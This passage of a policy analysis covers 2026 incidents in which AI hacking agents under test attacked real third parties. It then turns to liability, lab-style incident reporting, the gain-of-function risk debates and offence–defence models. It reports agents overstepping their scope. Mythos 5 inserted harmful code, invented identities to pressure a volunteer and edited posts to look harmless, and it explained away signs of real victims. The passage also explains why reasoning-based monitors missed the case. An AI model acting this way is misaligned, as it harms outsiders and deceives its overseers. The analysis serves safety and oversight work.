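The law firm Lowenstein Sandler writes that, according to public reports, OpenAI took about a week to trace the activity to its own testing, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then. OpenAI later found that the models had also compromised four accounts on four other public services. In late August, OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on the episode (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

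AISI also had an accident that month. It had deliberately connected its agents to the internet to give them the same access to tools as a human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert harmful code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The volunteer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

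AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the runs within an hour. That was much faster than at Irregular, but the staff found the traffic through general monitoring. AISI had nothing designed to watch the agents as they worked.

AISI's figures give a better idea than Anthropic's of how often a model may go out of bounds when it has a hard task, an open connection and reduced safeguards. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went out of bounds (21%), compared with one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These percentages are rough because the runs were not independent, as some agents reused accounts and material that an earlier agent had left in public, and because a faulty prompt in some runs made the task look impossible to complete without going out of bounds.

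METR (2026) reported at the end of August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. But a month later, OpenAI said that its models had accessed Australian government systems, according to a Reuters report that Johnson links to.

### Supplier error or model misbehaviour

Constantin reads the Irregular cases mainly as a failure to manage a supplier, because one company had misconfigured one set of tests. Had four laboratories separately lost control of four models, there would be more reason to worry about the models themselves. Anthropic took a similar view in July, when it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a test, and an alignment failure is when the model itself behaves in ways its makers did not want. The prompt had said there was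 no internet, so on this reading the models reasonably took real systems for part of the test.

That explanation relied on what the models had written in their reasoning, and Anthropic withdrew it in September. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. In the meantime, it had restarted the models partway through each transcript, changed the evidence they saw and recorded what they did next.

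Mistaking the internet for a simulation does not seem to fully explain why Mythos 5 attacked. Clues that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs without the preceding context, they were much more likely to interpret the outputs as signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had been reckless about the harm it might do.

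Of the other two models that Anthropic studied closely, Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Its mistake was like that of a human tester who misreads the contract. The research model stopped by itself, but it carried on attacking in most reruns, so its restraint may have been luck.

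AISI's accident is harder to blame on a supplier. Nobody had left a connection open by mistake, and the prompt named several systems as out of scope, though it didn't say how the agents could use the internet. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic reviewed this case in October and found severe overreach and dishonesty. By contrast, Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in its own four incidents.

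Both explanations are partly right. Either a sealed network or a model that stopped when it saw signs of a real victim would alone have prevented the Irregular intrusions. But Anthropic's September account is more convincing than its July one, because it relies on experiments and a developer has little to gain from making its own models look worse.

Commercial red teams could avoid a badly configured test network through better network management. A model that tends to explain away signs that it has gone too far is a bigger problem on a paid job, where the agent needs access to live systems.

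Newer models seem to do better. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these results, partly because the newer models took the harmful action only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Even so, at a rate of 30%, a red team could not rely on the model's restraint as its main safeguard.

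Nobody outside Anthropic seems to have confirmed this analysis yet. METR agreed to investigate independently, with access to a wide range of transcripts and permission for Anthropic's staff to share confidential information. The agreement was initially for eight weeks, extendable, and METR does not appear to have published its findings.

### New rules for test environments

Before July, Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It admits this in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which also explains how it paused outside tests of unreleased models' hacking ability and resumed them under new rules. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices:

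- The test environment should have no internet access by default, and the tester should verify this before every evaluation.
- Before the real runs, the tester should have the model try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access.
- The tester should confirm that the task has a solution.
- Every prompt should state what is in and out of scope, and should say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access".
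- A monitor should watch each run, alert a person and end the exercise if the model leaves its scope.

AISI made similar changes. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests, tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and revised how it designs evaluations before resuming most of its work around the start of October. The Australian government has also published guidance called *Securing AI testing environments*. But mistakes in setting up tests are hard to eliminate. The error that gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start in AISI's hardest test was discovered in December, after these reforms, though it affected the score rather than any outsider.

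Live monitoring looks more practical after these incidents than some vendors suggest. XBOW's Ziegler argued that agents work too fast for a person to stop them in time, but each run in Anthropic's four incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. Mythos 5 spent part of its run failing to register the accounts it needed to publish its package. A person alerted at that point would have had time to intervene.

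Anthropic checked whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. Those that block actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour reliably, but some that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A plain network block doesn't have this weakness, since it doesn't depend on the model's reasoning.

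Two of Anthropic's rules work poorly outside a laboratory. A red team that attacks a client's live systems often can't cut its agent off from the internet, so it has to limit which addresses the agent may reach. It also can't promise that the task has a solution, because a client with good defences may leave no way in. Anthropic and AISI both think that impossible tasks make models more likely to stray, so a commercial agent may be most dangerous to outsiders when the client is well protected. The agent's scaffold should therefore let it give up and report that it failed. In the January incident, Opus 4.6 attacked third parties after it was unable to abort.

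Anthropic enforces its rules by controlling who may test its models, so a red team that builds its agent on an open-weight model has not agreed to those rules.

### Who is liable for an accident

American prosecutors would struggle to charge anyone over these incidents. According to the Justice Department guidance that Johnson quotes, they must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. This is a serious obstacle in Irregular's case because, if its staff thought the network was sealed, they did not know that their tests were reaching anyone. Leonard Bailey would not bring such a charge under the present Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He also doubts that amending it would help, because such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. In Britain, section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act similarly applies only if the person knows that the access is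 unauthorised.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, put the opposing view to a Senate hearing in the week of Johnson's article. He said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on OpenAI's accident would make them read like an indictment that included the defendant's confession. The comparison shows well how serious the conduct was, but it adds a person who knew what was happening, and a prosecutor has no such person. The law has long-standing rules for holding a company responsible for what its employees know and intend, but no settled rules for AI models.

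Elimu Kajunju makes the other main argument against excusing companies, which is that only the first company to have such an accident could claim surprise. Irregular's intrusions with published dates happened in January, April and May, before any company had disclosed one, so Irregular could still claim surprise. AISI would find that harder, because it started its test with open internet access on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI acknowledges that it did not reconsider the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved.

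A victim could sue instead. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows private lawsuits, but only over a violation of the Act, so intent would again be a problem. The Act also rules out claims for negligent software design. An ordinary negligence claim doesn't require intent. The victim would argue that a competent tester checks for an internet connection before running an attack agent, and could point to Anthropic's list of precautions that might have prevented the incidents. But many American courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses caused by a stranger's carelessness, and a company that lost a few hundred rows of data might spend more on lawyers than it recovered.

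A court would also have to divide the blame. Irregular built an environment with an open connection, while Anthropic ran its models without their usual safeguards and used a prompt that did not limit where they could look. Anthropic's statement that it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone" is not a legal admission. The liability rule in the proposed SAFE AI Act would put at least some of the blame on the developer.

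Some of the people Johnson interviewed think the Federal Trade Commission could also treat these intrusions as an unfair or deceptive trade practice and fine the developers. Each victim would then not have to bring a case.

Victims also can't sue if they don't know they were harmed. Lowenstein Sandler points out that in both Anthropic's case and OpenAI's, the company that caused the harm held most of the evidence and looked at it only after something else prompted it. Shavell's worry that victims may never sue therefore applies here. If an intruder has copied personal data, a company may have to warn its customers, which it can't do until someone tells it about the intrusion. Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to ask whether their contracts with AI suppliers require notice of incidents that begin in a supplier's environment, but a stranger attacked by mistake has no contract with anyone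 involved.

Martin asked Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic whether any affected organisation was considering legal action or whether the police had been in touch. None responded.

### What laboratories have to do after an accident

An American laboratory must notify the government immediately if it finds it has released a select agent, one of the most tightly controlled germs and toxins, and must send a written report within seven days. No comparable rule clearly covered the 2026 incidents. California's 2025 law on advanced AI requires developers to report some critical incidents, but a model's loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

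Once they had found the problem, the companies acted fairly quickly without such a rule. Anthropic began notifying victims three days after it identified the incidents and published its account three days later. AISI took six days to tell OpenAI that one of its models was involved. A 24-hour deadline like the one for unexpected results in American pathogen research would have saved a few days. Earlier checks of the network and the logs would have helped more, because the fault at Irregular had gone unnoticed for about six months.

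A mandatory investigation could have established the extent of the problem sooner. In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland found live anthrax in a sample that Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army site in Utah, had sent out as dead. Dugway had been sending out such samples for about a decade. By July the Defense Department had traced them to 86 laboratories in the United States and seven other countries, and published the number. Like Irregular, Dugway had supplied many organisations with something it wrongly thought was safe. The case is also some evidence against inspections, because Dugway was subject to them throughout and still made the mistake for years.

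METR proposes something closer to the laboratory system. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has counted 44 cases of misbehaviour by leading companies' agents, including escapes from tests and made-up results. METR wants developers to track such incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The investigators would need to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

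Under present arrangements they would also need the developer's consent to inspect and to publish. In a separate study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help competitors. Readers at least know that evidence is missing, because METR had secured the right to tell them about the redactions. Federal inspectors don't have to negotiate such terms with a laboratory that holds select agents, because the regulations let them inspect it and copy its records without prior notice.

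## How the biosecurity debates weighed benefit against risk

Inspectors can check whether a laboratory handles a germ carefully, but someone else has to decide whether anyone should make the germ at all. Biologists have argued about this since late 2011, when they learned that two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 rarely spreads between people, but about 60% of the people with confirmed infections had died by then. Both teams made a dangerous virus to help defend people against it, and firms that build offensive AI agents justify their work similarly.

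### What supporters hoped to gain

Anthony Fauci, whose institute was a major funder of flu research, argued in 2012 that the benefits outweighed the risks. According to Medical News Today, he also thought scientists had not done enough to involve the public in the decision.

The most practical benefit was surveillance. If scientists knew which genetic changes helped bird flu spread among mammals, health officials could look for those changes in samples from birds and patients, and decide which strains needed a vaccine first. Michael Imperiale and colleagues, as summarised by Gillum and colleagues, argued that strictly controlled experiments could also show how viruses evolve and cause disease. Some supporters thought the most valuable result was proof that H5N1 could spread between mammals. Flu experts had disagreed about whether the virus could ever start a pandemic, and nobody could prove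 that it could spread this way without making a version that did.

### Comparing the work with safer research

Even a real benefit may not justify a dangerous experiment if a safer one would provide it too. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, took this test from the Nuremberg Code, a set of principles for medical experiments that followed the trial of Nazi doctors. The Code also requires an experiment that puts lives at risk to offer enough benefit to offset that risk. It concerns people who take part in experiments, as Selgelid (2016) points out in *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis that NIH commissioned. Lipsitch and his co-authors accept this but think the principle applies more widely. That seems reasonable, because people who catch an escaped virus have had even less say in the experiment than volunteers.

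Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, argued that because money spent on one flu project can't pay for another, an experiment's benefit is only what it adds beyond the best other use of the money. They agreed with a point supporters often make, that research brings benefits nobody can foresee, but replied that safer projects might bring such benefits too, so this was no reason to prefer the dangerous ones.

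Lipsitch and Inglesby also doubted the benefits supporters cited. Nobody had ever identified a pandemic flu strain before its pandemic began, and a genetic change that matters in one strain may do nothing in another. Some countries were already stockpiling H5N1 vaccine before the experiments, and the two saw no sign that the results had changed anyone's preparations.

Virologists reasonably reply that safer substitutes often behave differently from the real virus. Gillum and colleagues cite warnings that substitutes may not show how infectious a virus is or how long it survives. The critics' case therefore seems stronger against surveillance, where they could point to a poor record, than against basic research, where a substitute may not answer the question.

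The same comparison would help a client or regulator judge an offensive agent, since a list of the flaws it found doesn't show what a human team, a scanner or a weaker agent would have found for the same money. Irregular's test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same challenges is more useful, because the difference in their scores is roughly what a tester would lose by staying with the older model.

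### The chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, of a health-security centre in Baltimore, wanted numbers instead of assurances that laboratories were safe. Their 2014 article estimated the risk of work on a flu virus that was both deadly and easy to spread. It multiplied three quantities:

1. The chance that a worker catches the virus. American laboratories that handled select agents had reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level, over 2,044 laboratory-years. That is about 0.2% for each laboratory in each year.
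2. The chance that the infection spreads out of control. One simulation put this at 10–20%, and simpler models gave anything from 5% to 60%.
3. The number of deaths in a pandemic. Past flu pandemics infected 24–38% of the world's population, then about 7 billion, and Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the virus would kill between 1% and 60% of those infected.

The first two give a 0.01% to 0.1% chance each year that one laboratory starts a pandemic. The article put the deaths in such a pandemic at 2 million to 1.4 billion, but its own inputs give about 17 million to 1.6 billion. Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory does this work. In nearly every year nobody outside the laboratory would die, but the average is high because a very rare pandemic would kill so many people.

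A second estimate, based on records from Fauci's institute, was even worse. The institute had recorded three infections in 634,500 hours of work in its own laboratories, or about one infection a year for every 100 full-time workers. At that rate, the expected toll was between 10,000 and more than 10 million deaths per worker per year.

The range is wide mostly because the highest assumed death rate is 60 times the lowest. Lipsitch and Inglesby listed reasons their figures might be too high. For example, laboratories doing this work usually take extra precautions, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. But their figures could also be too low. They divided the infections at level 3 by the number of laboratories at all levels, because nobody had published a separate count of level 3 laboratories. Some other countries also had weaker safety standards.

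### Fouchier's once in 33 billion years

Fouchier replied in January 2015, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, that these averages described other laboratories. He assessed the precautions at his own, at the Erasmus Medical Center, and concluded that an infection there would spread to someone else far less often than once in 33 billion years. That is about 40 million times less likely than Lipsitch and Inglesby's upper figure, a difference that comes from eight changes.

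| Fouchier's change | Divides the risk by about | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only infections with viruses | 4 | None of the four recorded infections involved a virus, so he used "less than one" |
| Counts risk per worker, for a laboratory with 10 | 3.4 | The American laboratories averaged 34 people |
| Adds sealed cabinets, training and work in pairs | 10 | His assumption |
| Vaccinates workers | 3 | Studies of flu vaccines in healthy adults |
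| Gives antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | Studies of drug treatment |
| Assumes that vaccinated, treated workers shed less virus | 100 | His assumption, with studies cited in support |
| Quarantines exposed workers | 100 | Contacts fall from about 100 people to one or none |
| Assumes the virus spreads less well than pandemic flu | 2 | Results in ferrets |

Fouchier's estimate depends most on the three round factors of 10, 100 and 100. Without them, it would be once in about 330,000 years. That risk is still about 400 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's upper figure, but it no longer sounds absurdly safe. Fouchier openly said that he had assumed the factor of 10 and that the official assessment would have to measure each precaution properly. He also declared that he worked in the field, with European and American funding.

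He added that natural flu pandemics had occurred about every 30 years, so the next one was far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. This is true even on his critics' figures, but the research must still reduce the risk from natural pandemics by more than the risk it creates. Suppose ten laboratories each added the risk that Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated. If natural and laboratory pandemics were equally deadly, the work would have to prevent between 3% and 30% of natural pandemics to offset that added risk.

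### When precautions fail together

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) responded in the same journal with *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*. They first objected to treating an absence of recorded viral infections as evidence of a very low rate. Seeing none in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15% a year, only slightly below the 0.2% they had started with. Laboratories in China, Singapore, Britain, Russia and Taiwan had also recorded accidental viral infections. Similarly, twelve runs by an AI agent without an incident are weak evidence of safety, because so few runs can't rule out a substantial failure rate.

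They called the factor of 10 arbitrary and thought vaccination and drugs would make an infected worker perhaps five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times. They also thought Fouchier had counted some precautions twice, because many of the workers in the American records already had vaccines and prompt treatment when they fell ill.

Their best objection was that several of Fouchier's precautions could fail at once. Drugs and quarantine help only if someone notices the exposure. Fouchier credited them with cutting the risk by a combined factor of 500, but if one exposure in ten goes unnoticed, they can't cut it by more than a factor of ten. Neither would protect people in another building. In three accidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff sent out dangerous material that they believed was harmless or free of a dangerous contaminant. Irregular's accident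 was similar, because people who think a network is sealed have no reason to watch for an escape.

In their rejoinder, Lipsitch and Inglesby also used one of Fouchier's arguments against him. If viruses that spread between ferrets usually spread poorly between people, the experiments are safer, but they are also worse at predicting pandemics. If only a quarter of such viruses were dangerous to people, the risk would be a quarter as large, but health officials who relied on the results would focus on the wrong strain three times out of four. CDC specialists had said that they sent teams to Cambodia partly because of markers from this research, but nobody could tell whether using the markers had improved their decisions.

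Fouchier could fairly answer that animal studies teach basic biology even when they predict poorly, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that his extra safeguards deserved some weight. But multiplying the safeguards' failure probabilities as if they were independent badly understates the risk when one mistake can defeat several of them. Red teams should avoid the same error when they estimate the combined protection from a safety judge, a network block and a human monitor, since a wrong list of permitted targets could cause all three to fail.

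### The 2014 pause

By the time this exchange appeared, the US government had already paused new federal funding for the work. The White House science office and HHS announced the pause on 17 October 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*. It covered projects reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better able to spread among them through the air. Officials asked researchers who already had federal or private funding to stop voluntarily.

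The pause was narrow. NIH had more than 250 active projects on these viruses and identified 18 that might fall under it. People still disagreed about its limits. In NIH's *Gain of Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments* (2022), Imperiale and the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall complained about the pause's "vagueness and costs". Lipsitch and Inglesby supported the pause but wanted officials to clarify it quickly so that safer flu research could continue.

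In January 2015, Lipsitch went further and called for an end to work on potential pandemic pathogens, which he thought had little benefit for public health, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Dangerous pathogen research should be stopped for good*.

### What Gryphon Scientific could and couldn't measure

The government wanted an independent assessment before it ended the pause. Its advisory board on biosecurity, NSABB (2015), unanimously approved advice on how to design it in May 2015, and NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, to carry it out. Gryphon Scientific's *Interview Guides for Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) contains questions for people such as laboratory safety officers, hospital staff, local health officials and researchers who study wild animals.

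Gryphon Scientific's study of gain-of-function research took eight months. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, by the study's leader, Casagrande (2016), describes its three parts, which covered accidents, deliberate misuse and benefits. Gryphon compared modified viruses with natural ones, and the benefits of gain-of-function research with those of other research. The draft ran to about a thousand pages, and critics had little time to check it. Klotz (2015) had less than a month, so *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report* covers only the chapter on accidents.

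Gryphon found that only a small minority of accidents with the most contagious flu viruses would start a local outbreak, and only a minority of those outbreaks would become pandemics. Making a virus easier to spread raised both the chance of an outbreak and the number of people it would harm. Most other changes raised only one of these, or neither. Gryphon also found critical benefits in several kinds of flu research, including the work on transmissibility that Lipsitch wanted to stop.

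In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) take from the report a 0.002% to 0.1% yearly chance that an accident with this kind of research in the United States would cause a pandemic. Because that range covers the whole country, the implied risk per laboratory is lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, but it is much closer to theirs than to Fouchier's. If 20 laboratories shared the 0.002% risk equally, each would still be more than 30,000 times as risky as Fouchier thought his was.

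Casagrande had less confidence in absolute figures like these. Most laboratory accidents begin with human error, but Gryphon found very little data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes, so it borrowed error rates from other industries. Errors in the borrowed rates mattered less when Gryphon compared two viruses, because a rate that was ten times too high would be too high for both and leave the ratio between their risks unchanged. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) later argued for basic research on laboratory safety to help prevent accidents.

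Misuse was even harder to quantify than accidents. Gryphon had no reliable rate for thefts or attacks, so it calculated how often they would have to happen to be as dangerous as accidents, and found that once every 50 to 200 years would be enough. They could be this rare partly because a secretly infected member of the public is more likely to start an outbreak than a laboratory worker, whose employer watches for illness and can isolate them. Gryphon judged from past events that misuse deserved as much attention as accidents. Millett and Snyder-Beattie then doubled the accident risk to include misuse, which makes a rough judgement look like a measurement.

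Gryphon's approach might work well for offensive agents. The test accidents of 2026 did little known damage, whereas someone who steals an agent presumably wants to cause harm. One theft that led to a successful attack on a hospital could therefore outweigh many accidents. A regulator could estimate how many without predicting how often agents will be stolen.

Better data would not solve the lack of an agreed standard for acceptable risk. Gryphon could say that a change made a virus 20 times as risky, but the altered virus might still be less dangerous than a natural one in the laboratory next door. Casagrande asked whether it made sense to stop funding work on the first virus while continuing to fund work on the second. He thought that much of the argument over gain-of-function research was really a disagreement about how much risk to accept. Rules for red teams could be inconsistent in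 the same way if they restricted a firm's modest agent while anyone could download a more capable one.

### The 2016 recommendations

The advisory board's working group considered Gryphon's results alongside existing policy, the ethical analysis and the views of scientists and the public (NSABB, 2015). The board had no formula for turning those results into a decision. It then met on 24 May 2016 to finalise its advice (NSABB, 2016).

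The board concluded that most gain-of-function research did not need extra oversight. It was concerned about a small class of projects likely to produce a germ that was both highly virulent and able to spread widely among people. It wanted experts from several fields to review those projects before the government funded them, and to approve a project only if its benefits justified its risks and no safer method could answer the question equally well. The board accepted that some experiments should never go ahead, but left reviewers to identify them case by case. It also wanted the government to find ways to oversee privately funded work.

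Critics had therefore won agreement that reviewers should compare a project with safer alternatives. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* lists federal funding criteria from before the pause that already required this comparison. The American Association of Immunologists, which supported the research, also largely favoured the draft advice in its *AAI Comments to NSABB on GOF* (2016), with some reservations.

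HHS adopted a similar review in December 2017, and the pause ended after more than three years. In January 2019 the public learned from a press report that HHS had approved new experiments under this system. HHS had given no public notice and had not explained how it reached the decision, according to *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* (Inglesby and Lipsitch, 2020). So outsiders could not check whether the reviewers had looked for safer alternatives or how they had weighed the risks.

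### Scientists' responses to the 2026 ban

The July 2026 policy ended this case-by-case weighing for the most dangerous category of research. CIDRAP quotes the policy as stating that there are "clear cases" in which the possible benefits don't outweigh the risks, and that such research should not happen "in any circumstance". A reviewer who finds that a project falls in the banned category can't approve it, however useful it might be.

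Although Lipsitch had wanted to stop such work for more than a decade, he is unsure how strict this will be. SEJ reports that other scientists who favour tighter rules worry about the vague wording. Lipsitch and Inglesby's 2014 case concerned viruses that might start a pandemic, and that year's pause affected 18 projects. The projects NIH stopped in 2025 included many on tuberculosis, which their estimate does not cover.

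The strongest objections came from people who would rather make the research safer than stop it. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the country should invest in facilities and training instead, but he welcomed the attempt to hold foreign laboratories to American standards. Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection prevention at a California hospital, argued in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that ending the funding undermines the country's main defence against new diseases. Brenna Doran, a consultant in San Francisco, asked which gap the new review body would fill and who would choose its members.

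Officials reply that scientists may still develop vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests. Vangie Dennis, a surgical care consultant, also defended the policy's emphasis on oversight and transparency. But Salehi works in a hospital, and Doran and Dennis are consultants, so their comments are better evidence of professional opinion than of what research the country will lose.

Scientists are also divided about mirror organisms, according to Huxiu. Nobody has made one yet, so there is no record of accidents from which to estimate the risk, and the case for a ban depends on how bad the worst outcome could be. For projects that may still be funded after review, the policy doesn't set the standard of acceptable risk that Casagrande asked for ten years earlier, so reviewers will have to decide how much risk is too much.

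## Whether attackers or defenders gain more from offensive agents

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) informally describes the offence–defence balance as the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them. An agent that finds software flaws may help either side, depending on which acts first, because a flaw stops being dangerous once everyone who runs the software has repaired it.

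For software, the balance between attackers and defenders depends mainly on the cost and speed of four steps: finding a flaw, working out how to exploit it, writing a fix, and installing the fix on every machine. Attackers need only the first two. Defenders can skip the exploit, but they aren't safe until they have installed the fix. AI models have made it much cheaper to find and exploit flaws. They can also suggest fixes, but they help far less with installing them on old machines.

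### A browser maker and a hospital

A browser maker owns its code, employs people who can repair it, and sends updates to most users automatically. A hospital runs software that other companies wrote. It may need a manufacturer's approval before changing anything on a scanner, it can't easily switch off a ward's computers, and some of its programs no longer receive fixes. WannaCry, which hit organisations that had not installed an available fix, disrupted at least a third of NHS trusts in England, according to Britain's National Audit Office.

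The same agent can therefore help one organisation and hurt another. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) similarly argues that AI in general can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another.

### When knowledge helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask when publishing research prevents more misuse than it causes. Their questions also apply to flaws that an agent finds. They ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. The attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. On the defenders' side, they also ask how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to spread.

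The answers to these questions tend to favor defenders in software. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and many programs update themselves. Attackers are also fairly likely to find flaws without help, because new flaws keep appearing. Defense can be much harder in biology. There is still no vaccine for HIV, for example, so knowing how to make such a virus would help an attacker more than a doctor.

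Shevlane and Dafoe also discuss a case that resembles the hospital's. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to abandon the master-key system, which meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Old medical equipment runs on software, but replacing it may be more like changing those locks than updating a browser.

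"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would help defenders less often than publishing software flaws does, because AI misuse often exploits people's habits. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive, and a software patch can't stop people from trusting a familiar voice. This reasoning applies only partly to offensive agents, which mostly attack software but can also deceive people. During AISI's test, Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a volunteer.

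### What happens when both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe ask how the balance changes as attackers and defenders both invest more. Their model of hacking concerns zero-days, which are flaws that the software's makers and users don't know about. A program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each searching at random. The expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows is

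A × (N − D) / N

where neither A nor D can be larger than N. Suppose the program has ten flaws and both sides search equally hard. If each finds one, the attacker has 0.9 zero-days on average. If each finds five, the attacker has 2.5. If each finds nine, the number falls back to 0.9, and if each finds all ten, it is zero. More searching by both sides helps the attacker at first, because the two are unlikely to find the same flaws. It later helps the defender, who eventually leaves nothing for the attacker to find alone.

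The model assumes that programmers add no new flaws during the search and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the defender does better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, which they thought automated tools might make more likely. They considered the short-term effect of automation ambiguous, but expected defenders to win decisively in the long run if tools could find the large majority of a system's flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones.

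The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. That is reasonable for counting zero-days, but criminals also use well-known flaws. If an organisation installs only half of the fixes in time, an attacker can use A × (N − D/2) / N flaws against it, which is 3.75 when each side finds five and 5 when each side finds all ten. For this organisation, more searching by both sides never favours defence.

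### Firefox and Chrome

The strongest evidence that defenders gain more is that Mozilla made 423 security fixes to Firefox in April 2026, almost 20 times its monthly average for 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026).

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how the 423 bugs were found. Mozilla's AI system, using Mythos Preview, found 271 that were fixed in Firefox 150. People outside Mozilla reported 41. Mozilla found the other 111 itself, about two thirds of them with the same AI system and the rest with older methods. The AI system therefore found roughly four fifths of the total.

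The system gives a model one part of the code, tells it that there is a bug there, and asks it to find the bug and write a test that triggers it. It runs the test on a temporary virtual machine and discards claims that it can't reproduce. This solved the problem of too many false alarms, which had made Mozilla's earlier experiments impractical. Staff still had to remove duplicates, judge severity, and write and review fixes, and more than 100 people contributed code.

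One of the flaws Mythos found was 15 years old and another was 20. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, which means that normal behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. To take over a computer, an attacker would usually have to combine several flaws, because Firefox isolates the code that displays web pages. Mozilla's records also show that the models repeatedly tried to escape this isolation by a route that an earlier design change had closed. That change had removed a whole class of attacks at once, which is better for defenders than fixing the same kind of mistake hundreds of times.

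Google had similar results with Chrome. It fixed 1,072 security bugs in two June releases, compared with 1,036 in the previous 23, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Google* (2026).

These numbers count repairs and don't show how safe Firefox is. If Firefox had 500 serious flaws in March, Mozilla removed most of them in April, but if it had 5,000, many remained for attackers to find. Mozilla said in May that it had not found all the hidden bugs. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found another 81, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Mozilla had therefore not reached the point in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model where the defender has found everything, though it may have passed the point where further searching starts to help the defender.

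Later counts of published flaws won't easily settle whether attackers or defenders gain more. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla used to group many internally discovered bugs into one public advisory and now publishes one for each. They warn that these counts are not a reliable measure of security on their own.

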